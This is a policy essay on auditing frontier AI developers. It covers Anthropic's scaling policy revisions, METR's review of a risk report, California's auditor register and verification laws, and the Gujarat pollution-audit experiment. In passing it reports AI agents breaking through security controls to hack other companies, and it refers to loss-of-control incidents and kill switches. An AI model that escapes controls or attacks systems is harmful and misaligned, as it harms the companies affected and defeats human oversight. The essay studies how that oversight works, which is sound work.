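At least one of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded has changed a great deal. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. The original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

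The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, because if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead. An auditor who tests Anthropic against its own commitments therefore now has a less demanding standard for when the company should pause.

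Under the new version, Anthropic still promises to commission a third-party review about once a year. The review covers the policy's main procedural commitments and focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check whether Anthropic published a risk report every three to six months, showed the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, and updated its board each quarter on reports of noncompliance. The reviewer would not have to judge whether a risk report was right to call a risk low. Anthropic does not promise to publish the results and does not appear to have published any.

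Anthropic published a review of its own compliance in October 2024, listing four ways it had fallen short of the letter of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

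The late tests are the easiest breach for an auditor to prove, but the missing techniques matter more because testing without them can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic responded to the delay by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. That may well be true, but a compliance auditor the following year would have applied the six-month interval without objecting to it.

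The same thing can happen with a danger threshold. To track the threat more accurately, Anthropic revised its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The company's August 2026 risk report says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A compliance auditor would apply that threshold, while an adequacy reviewer would ask whether it is set at the right level.

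In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to respond to an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. If he is right, a framework is a poor predictor of what a developer will do, and checking compliance with it reveals only part of how the company manages risk.

Anthropic also keeps separate documents for legal requirements, including the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues considered this framework less comprehensive than the policy they graded. Auditors under a state law would most likely test the legal document, so a company could keep its more ambitious promises in a document that is not audited.

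### An adequacy review in practice

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has published something close to an adequacy review. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model it had made, causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of the relevant tests were too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

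METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. The most important question in Anthropic's employee survey was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was zero would have given the same answer. Five employees first chose a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, though Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

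METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. A reviewer who checked only procedure could have confirmed that Anthropic ran a survey and published a report without noticing that the survey couldn't support the conclusion. METR also expected Anthropic to correct parts of the report in response.

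The review also shows how much work it takes to assess adequacy. METR received the extra evidence on 6 March and published the results on 8 May (METR, 2026). In those two months, it reviewed one section of one report, and the review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use that right or redact anything.

Anthropic says that under its current policy, reviewers of its risk reports will be free to publish anything except confidential information. The company must commission a full external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can also request a full review, but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according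 to TNW and thezvi.

### Auditing the whole company, at four levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine both compliance and adequacy by comparing a developer's systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors could also define their own measures, so Brackwell could not protect itself by writing a vague rule.

The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. This is a wider range than the catastrophic risks in American frontier AI laws. Under the proposal, a single audit could focus on one area, but the full set of audits should cover all four.

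They would audit the whole company as well as its models, because risk comes from the way digital systems, computing hardware and governance interact. For example, Ashdown's eighth model passed every test, so a model evaluation would not have revealed the company's lapse. One manager could release a model before the test results came in, and next time the results might be bad.

The paper calls its four levels of confidence AI Assurance Levels, and auditors should get more access at higher levels and in broader audits. This access can include a model's internal workings and training processes, as well as company records and staff interviews. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, which Illinois also allows.

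| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly supports conclusions about a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at company-level risks | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
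| 3 | Auditors take fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine more of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough access and verification to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A higher level of assurance makes an auditor's conclusion more certain, but not necessarily more useful. An auditor could establish beyond doubt that Brackwell "considered" testing all eight models without telling customers anything about the filter. A quick adequacy review at level 1 might tell them more, even with less certainty. A law that specifies the level of assurance therefore also has to specify what the auditor must reach a conclusion about.

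The paper's many authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, which already assess AI developers or their models. Their experience is useful, but two of them, Murray and Papadatos, also worked on the framework-grading study, so the two works are not fully independent support for deeper audits.

### The arguments for each kind of audit

One argument for compliance audits is that they are fair, because a developer can read the rule before it acts. Two competent auditors should also usually agree on whether a developer released a model before its test ended. That makes the finding easier to defend in court and gives the auditor less power over a company's products. Compliance audits also give developers some certainty about when they have done enough.

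Reviewers who judge adequacy have no such standard to work from. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave it 5%. Both gave Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that the two projects measured different things, but a company facing a penalty would want to know which assessment counted. Anthropic similarly warns in its policy that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

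The reply is that compliance auditors get much of this clarity by leaving out the difficult question of whether the safeguards are adequate. The public cares whether a filter works, and Brackwell's certainty is of little use to anyone else. Compliance audits are also less clear than they seem when frameworks use words like "appropriate", because the auditor must either interpret them or accept the developer's interpretation.

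Supporters of adequacy reviews can also point to METR's work, since its reviewers found a weakness that a procedural check could easily have missed. The reviewers only compared Anthropic's conclusion with its evidence, as scientists do when they review a paper, which is a narrower task than choosing an acceptable level of risk for society. An auditor could similarly ask what analysis supports the Brackwell executives' claim that a 9% failure rate is acceptable.

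Opponents can reply that this only postpones the problem. Brackwell could make optimistic assumptions in its analysis about how many people would try to misuse the model, and someone would still have to decide whether those assumptions were good enough. If that person is a private auditor, a company could lose a product because of one firm's opinion. The EU's platform auditors faced similarly vague duties and mostly checked procedure instead, so a law that simply requires auditors to judge adequacy may not produce many real judgements.

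Adequacy reviews also depend on compliance work. TNW reports that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off, a failure the company disclosed. A reviewer could correctly approve the design of such a filter but, without checking the logs, miss that it was not running on some of the traffic. Compliance audits are therefore worth having even if the ultimate concern is adequacy, but they are a weak safeguard if the developer writes all the criteria.

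### Letting the state set a minimum

In a mixed design, the developer sets only some of the audit criteria. A public authority sets minimum requirements for frameworks, and the auditor checks that the developer's framework meets them and that the developer follows it. The federal FRONTIER Act would allow this. The result depends on the kind of minimum requirements the authority sets.

The law could require every framework to contain a numerical limit for safeguard failures but let the developer choose the number. Auditors could check this easily, and Brackwell could no longer rely on the word "appropriate". Brackwell could still choose a limit of 20% and pass, but the public would see the figure and could compare it with Ashdown's 1%.

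Alternatively, the authority could set the maximum failure rate itself. If it were 1%, Brackwell would fail and Ashdown would still have to answer for its early release. But the rule would also have to specify who attacks the filter, how skilled they must be and how long they get, because a company can get a low failure rate by hiring weak attackers. Such details go out of date quickly. Anthropic's early policy required it to use 1% of a model's computing budget to draw out the model's abilities during tests, but the company dropped that rule in 2024, saying that specific methods can become outdated.

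A third approach is to require the developer to argue in writing, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable, and have the auditor judge whether the evidence supports that conclusion. This suits risks that nobody can yet quantify, such as a model undermining its developer's oversight. It leaves more to judgement, so the authority should at least define the conclusion the developer must support. Otherwise Brackwell could make a convincing case for a claim too weak to show that the risk is acceptable.

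An authority could use the grading study to identify provisions that at least one company has already adopted, and require those first. Examples include G42's yearly outside audit and Naver's promise to repeat its risk evaluations every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Developers would struggle to argue that such provisions are impossible. This method helps least with limits on safeguard failures, because none of the twelve companies has set a good example. The authority would need its own technical staff or outside advice to set those limits.

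Lawmakers could also ask the auditor for two conclusions, one on whether the company complied with its framework and the state's minimum requirements, and another on whether its safeguards seem adequate. Penalties could depend only on the first, and the second could go to the regulator and, with necessary redactions, the public. Ashdown would then have to explain its early release, but its customers could see that its filter was much better than Brackwell's. If auditors kept criticising the same weakness at several companies, the regulator would have good evidence for adding a requirement to address it to the state's minimum.

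## Who may act as an auditor, and who oversees the auditors?

California has written rules for AI auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which makes auditors register with the state, and SB 813, which lets them apply for official recognition of their expertise. Illinois requires audits, but no agency there checks an auditor's qualifications before the work starts.

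SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating an AI system in California, and AB 1405's duties fall on auditors and a state agency. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

### AB 1405: a compulsory register

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' bill database (*AB 1405*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency will run the register. The same agency would have written the audit rules under SB 1047.

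A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has in place for an AI model and needs in order to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If Larkfield, the invented developer with the two-test rule, hires a firm to check whether both tests took place, that firm is conducting a covered audit even though no California law required Larkfield to hire it. The specialists who attacked Larkfield's filter are harder to classify. They examined a system that Larkfield may need in order to follow its framework, but they measured how often it failed and did not check compliance. The agency can adopt regulations and should probably settle this point early so that testing firms know whether to register.

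It is also unclear whether firms that carry out Illinois audits must register. In a California statute, "state law" would normally mean California law, but an Illinois auditor would examine a framework that the company must also follow under SB 53. AB 1405 protects audits required by other statutes that become operative before it does. This might exempt the Illinois audits, which start a year before California's ban, but registering would still be the cautious choice.

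To register, an auditor must give the agency:

- its name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any certifications or accreditations
- a description of its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claims about how accurate or reliable its methods are

The agency will publish this information, though an auditor can redact trade secrets from its operating procedure. Auditors must update the information within 90 days of a material change and must display their registration number in advertisements.

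The law does not require the agency to test an applicant's competence before issuing a registration number, and the register must state that California does not endorse anyone on it. Someone without auditing skills could probably register and would break the law only by taking on an audit, because an audit team must collectively have the skills the work requires. Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and few are. The agency can add professional standards, so registration requirements could become stricter without a new law.

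### Conflicts, reports and complaints

The conflict-of-interest rules in AB 1405 are broader than the Illinois ban on financial interests. An auditor may not have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee alone does not count. It may not audit its own work, including any control or assessment that it materially designed or carried out for the company being audited. It also may not assign to the audit anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

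People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the audited company until the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that rule. Larkfield's lead auditor could therefore apply for a job at Larkfield days after signing the report, so an auditor who hopes to work there still has a reason to be lenient.

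In the audit report, the auditor must explain the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, and whether the company followed the internal safety protocols within that scope. The auditor must also suggest a remedy for each deficiency where appropriate, and list any material gaps in access and anything within the scope that was not assessed. In Europe, auditors of online platforms often declined to judge compliance with duties that regulators were investigating. A California auditor could do the same, but would have to disclose the omission in the report.

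The auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting documents for at least 10 years. An auditor that uses the same work for an Illinois audit could have trouble complying, because Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor to keep copies. The auditor and developer would have to resolve this in their contract, for example by storing the papers securely on the developer's premises under the auditor's control.

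Under AB 1405, anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give them written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The bill also prohibits auditors from retaliating against employees who report violations.

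Those employees matter because few other people will have both the evidence and a reason to complain. A company might complain about an auditor over a harsh report but would probably stay quiet about an undeservedly good one, and the public may never see either. Complaints are therefore a poor way to find lenient audits, which should worry the state most.

Licensed accountants must register, but the law treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, and it gives them similar flexibility over what their reports contain. If the agency finds that an accounting firm has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This arrangement avoids giving accountants two sets of ethical rules. But the board would have to judge matters far from its usual work, such as whether a firm had enough expertise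 to audit safeguards against biological weapons.

The California Senate committee analysis *AB 1405* lists Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition as supporters of the bill and industry associations, including TechCA, as opponents. A hearing summary on Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and warned that a register without clear standards would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and create distrust. Her criticism still applies to much of the final law, since the state can list a poor auditor for years before anyone complains. But the register will show which methods auditors claim to use, which should make it easier to write better standards.

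### SB 813: optional recognition

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing risks and choosing methods to assess them. Companies, academic institutions and nonprofits can all apply. An IVO that conducts covered audits will still have to register under AB 1405.

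An applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and enough documents for the agency to verify its claims. The agency will write the detailed criteria. At a minimum, it must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

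An IVO may accept payment at market rates from those companies if the payment does not depend on the result, but the IVO must not depend on them for its operations or management. The EU's code of practice also rules out financial dependence, whereas SB 813 requires only that financial relationships not affect an IVO's judgement. An organisation that earned 80% of its income from Larkfield might therefore qualify in California if it persuaded the agency that its internal safeguards were good enough.

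The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These have to consider:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

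Each year, an IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The reports do not have to include audit results, so the agency may not learn from them how well an IVO audited Larkfield.

Before setting the criteria, the agency must hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the systems better than almost anyone, but their employers would prefer criteria that are easy to satisfy. Including competitors may help a little, because a company with strong safeguards has some reason to resist criteria that would let a careless rival look just as good.

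### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep patients' records. It became an AI bill in 2025 and then changed repeatedly, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

| Version | Who would oversee the private assessors | Effect in a lawsuit against a developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First AI version, 2025 | Attorney General | Certification is a defence to liability |
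| Later version, 2025 | Attorney General, with rules on conflicts of interest | Certification creates a presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | New state commission | None mentioned |
| Mid-2026 | New commission, or another one proposed in AB 1709 | None mentioned |
| Final law | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Under the first AI version, private bodies designated by the Attorney General would certify models, and a developer sued for injury or property damage could defend itself by showing that its model was certified at the time. If criminals had used a certified Larkfield model to wreck a factory's equipment, the factory's owner might have lost a lawsuit against Larkfield even with proof that the company had ignored serious warnings about its filter.

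Under the next version, a certificate would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the factory's owner could have overcome it with evidence that Larkfield was careless. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have protected developers much less than the original defence.

If a company was audited in accordance with a standard identified under SB 813, the final law treats that fact as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq finds the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help the plaintiff. Larkfield could cite its audit as a sign of care, and the factory's owner could reply that the auditor had warned Larkfield about its filter. Many courts would probably have considered such evidence even without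 the clause.

The summaries don't include the legislators' reasons for dropping the protection. One good reason would have been that it gave certifiers an incentive to be lenient. If a certificate excuses a developer from liability, developers will pay well for one, and a lenient certifier will attract more customers. The people harmed would suffer the consequences of a bad certificate, though they had no say in choosing the certifier.

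Removing the protection also removed the main reason to seek certification. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the final law as a "voluntary flexible framework" (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Larkfield could still hire an IVO to reassure customers or insurers, or to show Illinois that its auditor has "demonstrated competence". A developer with weak safeguards and little interest in reassuring others could ignore the law.

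The bill later dropped the proposed commission and gave its job to an existing agency. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the commission in January 2026 as a new body that the Government Operations Agency would establish, and names an organisation called Fathom as the bill's sponsor. The mid-2026 version moved the commission to a different agency and allowed a commission planned in another bill to do the work instead, which suggests legislators were already worried about creating two overlapping bodies. Using an existing agency avoided that overlap but left California without a specialist AI regulator.

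The definition of a covered audit also changed. Under an earlier version, the auditor would have assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security under state law. The final definition refers only to the internal controls, processes and systems a company needs for compliance, although an IVO still has to show that it can assess risk.

These changes made the bill easier to support, because by August it imposed no requirements on AI developers. In January 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee passed the commission version 5 to 2. On 30 August, the full Senate approved the final amendments 37 to 0. The committee and the full Senate are different groups, so the votes don't prove that the amendments persuaded anyone.

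### Executive Order N-9-26

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. To justify the change, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites a series of incidents in which AI agents broke through security controls and hacked other companies.

| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
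| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |
| Recommend changes to AI safety laws | None | 16 November 2026 |

The order's text supports a date of December 2027 for the register, although Mondaq gives both May and December. Registration will be optional for the following 13 months. The first Illinois audits begin in that period, so a developer could use the register to compare auditors if enough of them sign up early. The order sets a date for the IVO criteria but not for the first IVO designation.

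Newsom also told the agency to consult national experts on whether the state could require large developers to:

- host IVOs on site for periodic audits and evaluations
- have their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified
- build a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO regularly checking that it works

The experts also had to consider requiring developers to report more loss-of-control incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which also had shutdown and audit requirements.

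The order is easier to undo than a law. Both of its 2027 deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office, and his successor can change them, though the deadlines in the two laws would still apply. The order also gives nobody a right to sue if the agency is late.

### The November 2026 report

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes replacing much of the voluntary system that California created two months earlier. Newsom announced the report on 18 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu Agency account, dates it to 16 November, the deadline in the order. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on the report as outside experts.

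The report recommends that the state, not companies, set baseline safety standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The governor's announcement applies the standards to "all AI companies", whereas UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. The narrower reading is more plausible because continuous verification would be extremely expensive for a small company and the proposals concern catastrophic risk.

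The verifiers would be licensed IVOs, which would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess models continuously. They would give regulators their unredacted findings, so regulators would not have to rely on Larkfield's redacted copy. Unlike an Illinois auditor, a verifier who followed a model from training onwards could notice a skipped safeguard test before customers got the model.

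If there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, state officials could order an immediate shutdown, even if the verifier had not persuaded Larkfield to act. Larkfield could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat and lift it when the danger had passed.

The report also proposes that California license IVOs and be able to revoke the licence of any that loses its independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Losing a licence would end an organisation's work as a verifier, whereas an organisation that loses its designation under SB 813 could continue as an ordinary registered auditor.

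The state should also "consider" having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR, which reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs because they want to keep working with them. Officials would need to know which auditors could handle which jobs, so assignment would work better after licensing had begun. The next section considers whether assignment makes auditors more independent.

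Another proposal would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors and use the money to fund CalCompute, a public computing project. The surcharge would raise money from companies that can afford it, but it would also make outside scrutiny more expensive. If verification were compulsory, Larkfield could not avoid the surcharge by having no audit, but it would have one more reason to prefer a short, cheap one. A charge based on revenue or computing power would not create that incentive.

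None of these recommendations is binding, and most would need new legislation. California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention licensing auditors in the statement CalMatters quotes. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had advanced the debate on independent evaluation, which is not an endorsement of the licensing plan.

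Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its law, HB 797, only orders a study of licensing, and SB 384 appears to be the Senate counterpart.

### Four ways to decide who is qualified

A government can let auditors vouch for themselves, make them register, accredit those that pass an assessment, or ban anyone without a licence from auditing. Designation under SB 813 is a voluntary form of accreditation. The federal FRONTIER Act would use licences, but only for adequacy reviews.

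| | What someone checks before the first audit | Who can remove an auditor | Effect on supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-declaration (Illinois) | Only what the developer chooses to check | No regulator; the developer can hire someone else | Smallest |
| Registration (AB 1405) | Whether the auditor has disclosed the required information | State agency, with the Board of Accountancy handling accountants | Small: a fee and paperwork |
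| Accreditation (SB 813) | Expertise, methods and independence | State agency, but the auditor can keep working without the designation | Small while voluntary; larger if clients insist on it |
| State licence (November report) | Expertise and independence | State, and the auditor must stop work | Largest |

Two invented firms, Northgate and Fenlab, want to audit Larkfield. Northgate is an accounting firm with excellent procedures, but nobody there has ever tested an AI model. Fenlab is a group of six researchers who are very good at defeating safety filters but have no written audit method and poor computer security.

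Illinois requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence, so neither firm should get the job alone. But Larkfield first decides whether an auditor is competent, and if it wants an easy audit, it may decide that Northgate's outside consultants are good enough. The Attorney General could challenge that choice later, after the audit had missed something.

Both firms could register in California once they had completed the paperwork. Fenlab would have to write down its method, which would be useful in itself. Readers who checked Northgate's entry in the register might notice that the firm listed only accounting standards.

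An accreditor should reject both applications, Northgate's for lack of expertise and Fenlab's for weak security. If accreditation were voluntary, both firms could keep auditing, though Larkfield would have to explain to its customers why it had hired an auditor that failed to qualify. Compulsory licensing would force both firms to stop. Ideally, the two would combine Fenlab's expertise with Northgate's security, but that could take a year or more.

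Licensing is the strongest protection against bad auditors, but it is risky while there are few good ones. Suppose ten developers need an auditor, and three licensed auditors can each handle two developers at a time. Four developers would have no auditor, and revoking one licence would raise that number to six, so officials would feel pressure to tolerate poor work. The state could issue provisional licences, or limit a licence to one kind of risk so that a small group of biologists could qualify without expertise in cyberattacks.

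California's current sequence is to register every auditor, then recognise the best, and require a licence once officials have learned what good work looks like. This makes sense for a new profession, but if the most dangerous models arrive before licensing does, even the least qualified registered auditor will be free to check them. A reasonable compromise would be to require licences first for reviews of whether safeguards are adequate, where mistakes are most dangerous and hardest for outsiders to notice, and to let registered firms continue with simpler compliance checks.

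Whichever model a state chooses, its officials also need to inspect finished audits. Northgate could hire two respected researchers, get a licence and then give them almost no time on the Larkfield audit. An inspector could not discover this from the licence application, and would have to read the audit file, see who did the work and repeat some of the tests. AB 1405 lets the agency obtain the information it needs after a complaint, but does not require it to inspect a sample of audits each year. The agency could start such inspections under the professional standards it is allowed to adopt, if the Legislature gave it the staff.

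## Can an auditor paid by the developer be independent, and who is liable for a bad audit?

An auditor that a developer chooses and pays can report honestly, but it has a financial reason to be lenient. In a randomised experiment in India, changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The threat of lawsuits might also discourage bad audits, but it is probably a weak deterrent when the harm is rare and the auditor is small.

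### How a developer can influence its auditor

Suppose Fenlab, the invented six-person research firm, has fixed its poor computer security and now audits three developers for $1 million a year each. One of them, Larkfield, dislikes Fenlab's description of a skipped safeguard test. Fenlab would feel pressure to soften it even without a threat, because it knows that Larkfield can hire another firm next year and that losing Larkfield would cost it a third of its income. Other developers may also notice which auditors write lenient reports.

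An auditor that also sells other services to its client has more to lose from a harsh report. If the accounting firm Northgate earns $1 million from auditing Larkfield and $5 million from advising it, a harsh report puts all $6 million at risk.

Even an auditor that takes no fee needs access to the developer's models, records and staff. Without a legal right to that access, the auditor depends on the developer's goodwill. The Illinois Act gives the auditor a right to the necessary materials, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

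People also move between auditors and developers. An auditor may hope for a job at Larkfield, and a former Larkfield engineer may have to judge controls that her friends designed. California's new rules deal better with the former engineer's conflict of interest than with the job-seeking auditor's.

Auditors can be biased without being consciously dishonest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, disclosing a conflict of interest warns readers but does not remove the bias.

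### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Even with these rules, many auditors were probably skipping some measurements, since factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant.

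Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They randomly put about half the factories into the reformed system and left the rest under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These visits were called back-checks.
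- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To measure the old system's accuracy, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of factories that had kept it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had put 73% of their readings just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

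Under the reformed system, that figure fell to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution at factories in the reformed group than at its other factories. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest firms. But the reform did not end false reporting. Auditors in the reformed group still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

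About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these factories had the most to lose from accurate reports.

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got the same package. Separating the effects by testing all 16 combinations of the four reforms would have left only about 30 factories in each group. The accuracy bonus came a year after the other parts, and the researchers found signs that it helped by itself, but that comparison was not randomised.

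The parts probably also depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated its measurements. With back-checks alone, factories would still choose their auditors, so auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. Legislators who adopted only random assignment therefore could not assume it would cut false reports by 80%.

### Would the same reforms work for AI?

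Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The closest match in AI to the audits they studied is a compliance audit of facts that someone else can check. A second auditor could check Larkfield's test logs to see whether both safeguard tests took place, much as an engineer could return to the same chimney.

Back-checking an adequacy review is harder. Suppose Fenlab gets past Larkfield's filter in 12 of 400 attempts, and a second team succeeds in 36. Fenlab may have been lenient or the second team more skilled. The researchers in Gujarat could pay auditors for accuracy because there were fixed limits and a standard way to measure each pollutant. But paying AI auditors when their results match a back-check could reward them for copying the checkers' methods.

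The markets are also very different. Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms in each year of the experiment, and a single team could audit up to 15 factories, so no team had to depend on one factory for much of its work. A specialist AI auditor might have only three clients. Random assignment also requires several qualified auditors, and there may not be several who can review safeguards against biological weapons.

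Even accurate reports may not change a developer's behaviour. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the factories. An Illinois fine would probably deter the largest AI developers much less than the threat of losing electricity deters a factory.

Two lessons should apply more widely. First, certifying auditors and limiting how long they may keep a client did little in Gujarat while nobody checked the audits. Second, a fee below the cost of the work is a warning sign. A state could learn a lot by asking auditors what Larkfield paid them and how many hours they worked.

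### What changed in financial auditing

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. It then stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had almost disappeared.

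Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It restricted the other services auditors can sell to their audit clients and made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them.

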